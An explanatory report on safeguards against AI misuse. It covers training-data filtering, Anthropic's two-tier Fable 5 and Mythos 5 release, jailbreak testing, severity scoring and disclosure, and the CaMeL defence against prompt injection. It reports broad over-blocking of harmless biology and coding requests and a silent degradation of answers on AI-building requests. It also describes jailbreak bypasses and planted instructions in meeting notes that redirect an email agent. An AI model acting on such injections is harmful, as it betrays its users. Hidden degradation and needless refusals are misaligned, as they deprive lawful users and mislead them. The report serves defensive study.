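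A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was left out of its training data. After refusal training, the models trained with blanks refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary questions hardly any more often. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only has to distinguish familiar material from unfamiliar. The model trained with document filtering did this badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

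### Confining knowledge to removable parts

All filters depend on labels and will miss some dangerous documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, set aside a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on a document labelled dangerous, only that part changes. When it trains on a document labelled safe, that part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Unlabelled documents can change any part of the network. After training, the developer sets the weights in the reserved part to zero.

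The method can cope with missing labels because unlabelled dangerous text also tends to change mainly the reserved part of the model, which has already begun to specialise in it. In a small model trained on English and Spanish, it removed Spanish more thoroughly than filtering did whenever some of the Spanish text was unlabelled. It also removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, but slowed general learning by about 6%. These models had at most 254 million weights, far fewer than current commercial ones.

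Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression during training. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary steps, they then took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. In simplified form, this step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{removed}}(\theta)$$

where θ is the model's weights, η the current step size, c a constant and L the loss on the removed text. Ordinary training has a minus sign in place of the plus, because it lowers the loss.

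The table shows how many tokens of training each model needed to predict text on the removed subject as well as an unfiltered model does.

| Study | Subject removed | Weights | RMU | Document filtering | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million | 13 million | 85 to 92 million | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1.03 billion | 0.15 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million |

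RMU does slightly better than filtering alone in Glarou and Jaggi's row because they applied it to a model they had already filtered. Their own method lasted 20 times as long as filtering. Its advantage grew with the size of the model and was only threefold in a model with 113 million weights.

The bottom row also gives reason for caution about filtering. The WMDP-Bio papers average about 6,200 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers, and even 2.09 million is only about 340. The two studies measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted 305 million tokens. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which probably takes far less text than learning the specific facts that WMDP-Bio tests. How durable filtering seems therefore depends heavily on the test.

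### Facts and skills

Filtering suits knowledge that is rare and precise. An unusual property of a particular virus may appear in only a few papers, and a model not trained on them is unlikely to guess it. Filtering seems less suited to changing behaviour. Other researchers found that removing toxic text sometimes made it easier to get harmful answers from models, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no specialised knowledge to be rude or comply with a bad request, so these behaviours don't come from a small set of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

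Skill at attacking software is probably a poor target for filtering too. Finding a flaw in a program requires understanding what the code does, and so does repairing it. A developer could remove hacking manuals from the training data, but a model that programs well would keep most of the underlying ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. The model started from the published fixes, which no training filter could have withheld.

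Even rare facts may be harder to keep from a stronger model. Larger models learn more from each example, so a few documents that the filter misses could matter more. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, trained in 2019 on English pages, picked up some French from phrases quoted in those pages. A model that understands ordinary biology deeply might also work out some of the missing facts by reasoning. The largest models in these filtering studies had 6.9 billion weights and little ability to reason, so we can't tell from them how often this would happen. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they measured how well the models predicted medical text and answered exam questions, not whether they could solve new problems.

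### The cost to lawful biology

A filter that removes dangerous biology also removes some useful biology. According to Shilov and colleagues, the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and expect better classifiers to remove fewer harmless documents.

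The measured harm to other subjects is small and mainly affects those closest to the filtered material. Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities. Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict filter mostly damaged knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model became somewhat worse at biology questions, though less so than one trained with token filtering.

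These averages may hide larger losses for a few people. A vaccine researcher works on many of the subjects that a filter removes, because the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous. If a classifier wrongly blocks the researcher, the developer can grant an exemption, but knowledge missing from the weights is missing for every user, including those the developer trusts. The researcher can make up for some of the gap by giving the model the relevant papers, but an attacker can do the same.

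### Why open-weight models need it most

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, classifiers and account rules no longer apply. Any protection has to be in the weights, and refusals trained into the weights are easy to remove. Some open models barely refuse to begin with. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

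Its successor, GLM-5.3, is no better protected. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their finding agrees with SaferAI's on the earlier model.

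Open models are also close behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

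The gap in cybersecurity is longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months for two earlier open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

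These estimates suggest that safeguards on closed models can protect the public by themselves for only a limited time. If a closed model becomes able to give dangerous help with biology, an open model may be able to do the same within a year, and probably sooner. Anthropic's restricted release of its strongest cybersecurity model gave defenders a head start of about that length. Developers of open models could prolong the delay in biology by filtering their training data, but they have to decide to do so before training begins.

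### Which developers filter

Few developers say much about how they filter training data. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had filtered harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from the training data of its open-weight model (Fortune, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues found that several large companies mentioned filtering, but none explained exactly what they had removed, how much, or how well the filtering had worked. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep such details secret because of competition and concern about copyright.

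The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the clearest public account of training-data filtering from that year, but its filter had a different purpose. The developers removed personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. They left detection tailored to specific harms for future models, and they do not mention weapons.

For most other open models, outsiders cannot check whether the developer filtered the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. Their developers may still have filtered it. Testers can look for indirect evidence, such as a model that does well in ordinary biology but unusually badly on questions about dangerous pathogens. GLM-5.2 shows no obvious gap of this kind, since SaferAI found it only a few months behind leading closed models on both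 biology and cybersecurity tasks.

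## Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model with two levels of access

A developer who keeps a model's weights private can leave an ability in place and decide who may use it, whereas filtering the training data takes knowledge away from every user. Anthropic did the former on 9 June 2026, when it released one model in two forms. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safety classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations with the cybersecurity restrictions lifted.

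Anthropic at first considered models of this class too dangerous for general release, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). In April it gave the earliest one, Mythos Preview, only to cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model released in June was at least as capable in most respects, so Anthropic's decision to release it to the public depended on the safeguards around it.

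### Passing flagged requests to a weaker model

When a classifier flags an exchange with Fable 5, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The classifiers look for cyberattacks, most questions about biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one. Anthropic treats distillation as a safety problem because the competing model may lack safeguards, though Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prevent it.

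The fallback makes a false positive matter less, because someone with a harmless question still gets a competent answer. A criminal gets only the help that Opus 4.8 already offered. Anthropic could therefore use a much broader filter than before. In early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. That is far above the 0.05% of exchanges that its January 2026 classifiers would have refused, though the two figures are not directly comparable because a session contains many exchanges.

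Earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5 launched with nearly all of biology blocked. Anthropic was no longer sure that the narrower filter was enough, partly because of a test involving adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, without training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

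Anthropic also applied one restriction without notifying users. According to the system card, quoted in Willison (2026), it made Fable 5 less effective on requests related to building advanced language models, by means such as altering the prompt or the model's internal activity. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and Willison believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts the visible filters as frustrating but consistent, and calls the hidden ones the damaging part of the safety story. Without a visible fallback, a researcher may not know to turn to another tool and may draw the wrong conclusion from a weakened answer.

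### The safety margin

Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In a later post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups. In the table, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system.

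| Group | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block until there are better checks on who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
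| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

The margin also limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 (harmless) to 100 (harmful), dangerous requests score above 70, and the classifier blocks everything above 40. A jailbreak that lowers every score by 20 lets through requests that would normally score up to 60, none of them dangerous. If the classifier blocked only scores above 65, the same jailbreak would let through requests that would normally score up to 85, including dangerous ones. Real jailbreaks do not lower all scores equally, so a margin helps less against one that works best on the most dangerous requests.

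Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classifies a jailbreak that reaches only into the margin as minor. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak is the most serious kind. The margin also disadvantages lawful users, because a programmer whose harmless request falls inside it gets a weaker model's answer.

### Tests before the launch

Anthropic reported that participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. One outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the model's safeguards also held in FAR.AI's test in July. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could take 400 turns over a short hacking task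 and go back whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than the company's earlier public models, but most of the tasks were simple.

The UK AI Security Institute got further. Anthropic's launch post mentions only that the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief testing period. Drawing on the model's published documentation, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the institute had a jailbreak for single questions within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent.

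In February 2026, the institute had developed a stronger black-box attack that learns from which inputs get through. In April, it took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CNAS sees this as the start of a period in which jailbreaks are easier to find. It sees Fable 5's broad filters as a consequence, because developers facing such attacks often have to block harmless requests too.

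Anthropic said at launch that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and resource-intensive enough to detect before anyone used them at scale. Its safeguards therefore depend on someone noticing an attack in progress.

### Detecting misuse across many requests

To make such attacks easier to notice, Anthropic began keeping all traffic to Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after the 30 days in almost all cases. The records can help Anthropic spot an attacker who splits a project into harmless-looking requests.

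Suppose an attacker is k times as likely as an ordinary user to send a certain kind of request. If each request counts as separate evidence, then after n of them

$$\text{odds of misuse} = \text{starting odds} \times k^n$$

With starting odds of misuse of one to a million and k = 3, one request raises the odds to only three to a million. After ten requests the probability of misuse is about 6%, and after 15 it is about 93%. But if the attacker sends those 15 requests from 15 accounts that nobody links, each account still looks almost certainly innocent.

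The calculation is too optimistic in one respect. A pattern of requests can show what somebody is working on, but not whether they have permission. A professional penetration tester sends such requests all day, so the fifteenth adds very little evidence to the first.

Keeping the data creates problems for customers, some of whom handle confidential material and had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing. The consultancy Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that safety monitoring and possible government visibility are now closely linked. Anthropic responded in September with a system it had developed with more than 100 customers. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, automated monitoring continues, but the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and the customer's own staff normally carry out any human review. This answers much of the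 privacy objection, but it also means that a company reviews its own employees, and separate stores will probably make it harder to connect an attacker's activity across several customers.

### Suspension and return

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the United States had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

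The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with Amazon and the government. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them as operating and defending critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

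It came back with a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

### The dispute over the bypass

The government's case rested on the source and on Anthropic's response. Officials said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS says that researchers at several other companies had also reportedly got past the safeguards, and that the order came when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. An official who has just heard that a public model will help with hacking does not know how far the technique extends, and waiting to find out is risky.

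Anthropic replied that the letter contained no details and that it had received only verbal evidence. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to review a codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. Its later tests supported this account. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit.

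These tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new. They are weaker evidence about the technique itself, because less capable models would succeed on easy examples whether or not the bypass also worked on hard ones. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had a stake in both claims, but the government did lift its controls.

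The order was also poorly matched to the danger. A jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, but if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have let an American criminal keep access. It also covered Mythos 5, whose users already worked without the cybersecurity safeguards that the bypass evaded. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, points out that the same tools help attackers and defenders, so a shutdown also takes them away from the people who repair flaws.

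Anthropic warned that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. It still accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is fair, transparent and set out in law. CNAS also blames the lack of a standing process. It proposes that the US government's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, and match the response to the risk.

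The new classifier was an awkward compromise. It produced more false positives, and if Anthropic was right about the bypass, it added little security because an attacker could get the same help from a weaker model. If the government was right, the classifier closed a real gap, but only for the reported technique.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Part of the trouble was that the two sides had no common way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and CNAS has proposed its own. The two scales have three questions in common.

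| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help it unlocks? | Capability gain over existing tools | Unlocks |
| How many harmful tasks does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it work only on single questions, or also on long tasks by an agent? | No separate score | Depth |
| How much effort turns it into a working attack? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate score |
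| How easily can others obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

In Anthropic's draft, reviewers score each of the four qualities and add up the results to reach a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may not lower the level, but they may raise it when the formula seems to underestimate the risk, for example because the problem has no quick fix. A jailbreak that offers no capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other qualities.

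The draft illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which was made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same behaviour would get level 0. By that standard, Amazon's finding would score at or near level 0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct.

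This scoring method is a sensible way to decide whether to withdraw one product, because withdrawing it achieves little if other products give the same help, but it is a poor guide to the overall danger. As open-weight models improve, jailbreaking a closed model gains an attacker less, so the jailbreak's score falls even though more people can now do the harm. Because the scores are added up, a very powerful jailbreak known to only one person also gets a lower total for being hard to discover. Reviewers can correct for this, but the result then depends on who the reviewers are.

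### Reporting jailbreaks

The company whose model was jailbroken is usually the one that reviews the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that the company therefore has a reason to play down the severity, because developers like to advertise that their models survived testing. It also has a legal reason to do so, since a written record of a known weakness could help someone sue.

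Many developers offer researchers no suitable way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to weapons, but participants must sign agreements not to discuss their findings without permission, even after the company fixes the flaw. It is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

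After the suspension, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 on better terms. Anyone may submit a jailbreak without signing such an agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Anthropic does not pay for submissions, and it has no equivalent channel for jailbreaks involving chemical or biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the government had intervened over cybersecurity.

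They want developers to publish their grading rules and to let researchers describe a finding in general terms once the problem is fixed. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report, notify every affected company and the government at the same time, and allow publication after a fixed period. Ordinary software security has worked this way since 1988, when a coordination centre now at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute began taking reports.

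Google objects that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The new Fable 5 classifier took about two weeks, which supports their reply for a narrow technique, but its false positives show that a fast fix can be imprecise. A clearinghouse would also be a valuable target for thieves because it would hold working jailbreaks for many models.

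### Who gets the less restricted model

Trusted access gives the provider information that a classifier lacks. According to Anthropic, a lawful penetration test differs from an attack in who is doing the work and who authorised it. A provider that has checked both beforehand can allow the request.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists. The biology programme, which Anthropic developed with the US government, relaxes only the restrictions that affect biological research, so an approved biologist cannot use the model to write exploits. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and government and corporate partners.

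These programmes leave out people who would use the models well. Before the suspension, Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to widen access. A European hospital may run the same software as an American one and face the same attackers. Within any country, a large company with a security department can more easily show that its work is legitimate than a volunteer who maintains a widely used program can.

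Outside evaluators can lose access too. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. Two other organisations tested the cybersecurity safeguards of Fable 5.1, and Gray Swan ran automated attacks on them. But the UK institute had made quick progress against Fable 5, so its absence removed one of the more demanding tests.

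Anthropic has reduced the disadvantage for small defenders by loosening restrictions on the public version. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for software vulnerabilities, though requests for penetration testing or exploit writing still go to Opus models. A volunteer can therefore find a flaw without applying for special access, but may have to use a weaker model to prove that the flaw matters.

### Shared, stolen and resold access

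A provider can vet a person or organisation, but the model answers whoever is using the account. Unauthorised people reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attackers were using AI models through illicitly resold access.

The risk grows with the size of a programme. Suppose 150 organisations each give access to 20 employees, and each account has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being misused or stolen in a year. The probability that this happens to at least one of the 3,000 accounts is

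$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 95\%$$

These figures are invented, and accounts within one organisation would not fail independently, but the example shows why careful vetting cannot be the only protection. Keeping the programme small enough to be secure would also exclude most defenders.

An account with fewer restrictions is also more valuable to a thief. Someone who buys a stolen Fable account still has to get past its classifiers, but the buyer of a stolen Mythos account doesn't face those Anthropic has lifted for its owner. The provider then depends on noticing a change in behaviour, such as a hospital's account starting to probe a bank's systems.

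Ordinary accounts can be misused in large numbers. Anthropic says that companies that distil its models often use thousands of fake ones. It has made distillation harder by preventing new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the model's reasoning, a known way to extract that reasoning. Strict identity checks at registration would also help, but they would burden every honest customer and miss anyone who buys resold access.

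### From Fable 5.1 to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has steadily narrowed the margin. For the August update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, it rewrote the classifier's rules with outside experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic says that Fable 5 can now interpret laboratory results and help doctors with clinical questions, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. In September, the cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5.1 reduced interventions in coding sessions by about 60%. Both changes suggest that Anthropic could have avoided many of the blocks at launch with more time, as it said when it chose to release early.

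Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November with the same two levels of access. By then Anthropic had expanded both verification programmes, and its cheaper public model, Opus 5.5, was strong enough to need similar treatment. The table gives results for Opus 5.5 without safeguards beside those for the restricted Mythos models.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
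| Simulated cyberattacks | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Finding known software flaws again | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

On all three, the cheaper model beat the Mythos version that Anthropic had restricted in September. This is a problem for the fallback design, which is safe only while the model that takes over cannot do serious harm itself. Anthropic can keep using an older model as the fallback, but then lawful users whose requests are wrongly flagged get a model that is further behind the newest one with every release. It can also put safeguards on the newer model, and it now asks security teams to apply for access to Opus 5.5's advanced cyber abilities as well.

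### Models with the safeguards off

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of OpenAI's newest models show how much now depends on these restrictions. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The testers turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards to measure their underlying ability.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Experts had spent five months building the network and expected it to last.

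The test was easier than a real attack because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the models a head start. Members of the public might not be able to do the same, because the public versions have their safeguards on. But the test does show what someone could gain from a universal jailbreak or a stolen account with unrestricted access, at a price that would not deter many criminals.

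Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, which helped design the network, responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. If open-weight models remain six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, one with similar abilities could appear in the first half of 2027, and its users would not need an account.

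## CaMeL: limiting what a deceived agent can do

Vetting a user does not screen the text that the user's agent later reads. An agent that answers email, browses the web or looks at pictures takes in material from strangers, and the model receives it in the same stream of tokens as the user's request. Willison (2025) points out in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that there is no known reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that stream and ignore them in another. Warnings in the prompt, extra training and filters have all failed against adaptive attacks. A designer can instead assume that planted text will sometimes deceive the model, and limit what the agent can do when that happens.

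CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is the best-known design of this kind. Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which proposed dividing an agent's work between two models, a planner and a reader. The planner receives the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never sees an email, a web page or anything else a tool returns. The reader processes that untrusted material, but has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or an address.

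In CaMeL, the planner writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, runs the program and calls the tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how the interpreter tracks data. Every value has tags, called capabilities, that record where the value came from and who may read it. When the program computes a new value from old ones, the interpreter carries the tags over. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

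### One request, step by step

Willison describes an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Suppose someone else has planted an instruction in those notes.

1. The planner, which has only the request, writes a program that finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
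2. The interpreter fetches the notes and tags them as untrusted.
3. The reader extracts a name and an address from the notes, and the interpreter tags both as untrusted too.
4. The interpreter fetches the document, along with a list of the people who may read it.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the policy.

An organisation might choose this policy for sending a document d to a recipient r:

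$$\text{allow}(r, d) \iff r \in \text{Contacts} \;\text{ and }\; r \in \text{Readers}(d)$$

If the check fails, the agent stops or asks the user. The outcome then depends on what the planted text tries to change.

| Aim of the planted text | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Add a step, such as forwarding other files | Nothing happens, because the planner never reads the notes |
| Replace Bob's address with a stranger's | The policy fails, and the agent stops or asks the user |
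| Replace Bob's address with that of another contact who may read the document | The document goes to the wrong person |
| Name a different document that Bob may read | Bob gets the wrong document |

Dividing the work between two models stops the first attack but not the second. Debenedetti and colleagues found this flaw in the 2023 proposal. The reader model can be deceived into returning a false address, and the plan then sends the document there. CaMeL's tags and policies prevent this.

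The last two attacks succeed because they replace a value with another that the policy permits. A stricter policy could block any address taken from the notes, but it would also block the honest request, since the user said Bob's address was there. Asking the user to confirm every time would catch the wrong recipient only if the user checked the address carefully.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

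Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, give a formal version of what CaMeL promises. Let u be the user's request, e the descriptions of the tools, and x everything the agent reads while it works. The planner produces a program π from u and e alone, and

$$\pi = \text{Plan}(u, e), \qquad \text{Actions}(\pi, x) \in \text{Paths}(\pi) \;\text{ for every } x$$

Here Paths(π) is the set of sequences of tool calls that the program allows. Text a stranger writes in x can influence which of these sequences the agent follows and which values it uses, but cannot add a new sequence. This property is called control-flow integrity. CaMeL also guarantees that no call runs unless it passes the policy.

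Both promises hold however persuasive the planted text is, which is what distinguishes CaMeL from a filter. They depend on four assumptions:

- The request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. A user who pastes a stranger's text into the request breaks this assumption.
- The tools that the operator has marked as trusted return honest data.
- The policy denies the calls that would do harm.
- The interpreter tags every value correctly.

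The published interpreter does not fully meet the last assumption. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that it can miss a dependence on secret data. If a program changes a variable only when an account balance is below some amount, the variable reveals something about the balance even when it stays the same, but the interpreter updates the variable's tag only when the change happens. The system also retries after a program fails, and whether the policy blocked each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret. Twenty such facts are enough to identify one value among about a million (2²⁰).

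These faults are in one implementation and can be repaired, but CaMeL has no mathematical proof that rules out others. Garby and colleagues built a similar system that has such a proof, checked by computer.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most evaluations of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a set of simulated offices, bank accounts, Slack workspaces and travel sites. Each test gives an agent an ordinary task, plants an attacker's instruction in something the agent will read, and records whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker got what they wanted. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced 97 tasks and 629 combinations of a task with an attack, and later versions have 949 combinations.

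Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared defences on GPT-4o in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. They could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so its row gives the published figures. The sanitizer is their own defence, a language model that removes suspicious instructions from tool outputs.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
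| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |

CaMeL lowered the share of tasks the agent completed by about 29 percentage points when there was no attack. Under attack, the agent with CaMeL completed slightly more of the user's work than the unprotected agent. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

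The sanitizer looks like the better choice on these figures, but they cover only attacks that were fixed in advance, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues themselves conclude that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that rewrites its planted text after seeing which versions succeed. The filter PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten ones succeeded 28% of the time. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. If its policies are right, rewording an attack should not help, because the interpreter does not depend on how the text is phrased. However, CaMeL also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models.

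In independent reruns, CaMeL reduced task completion more than the published figures suggest. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for the competing system.

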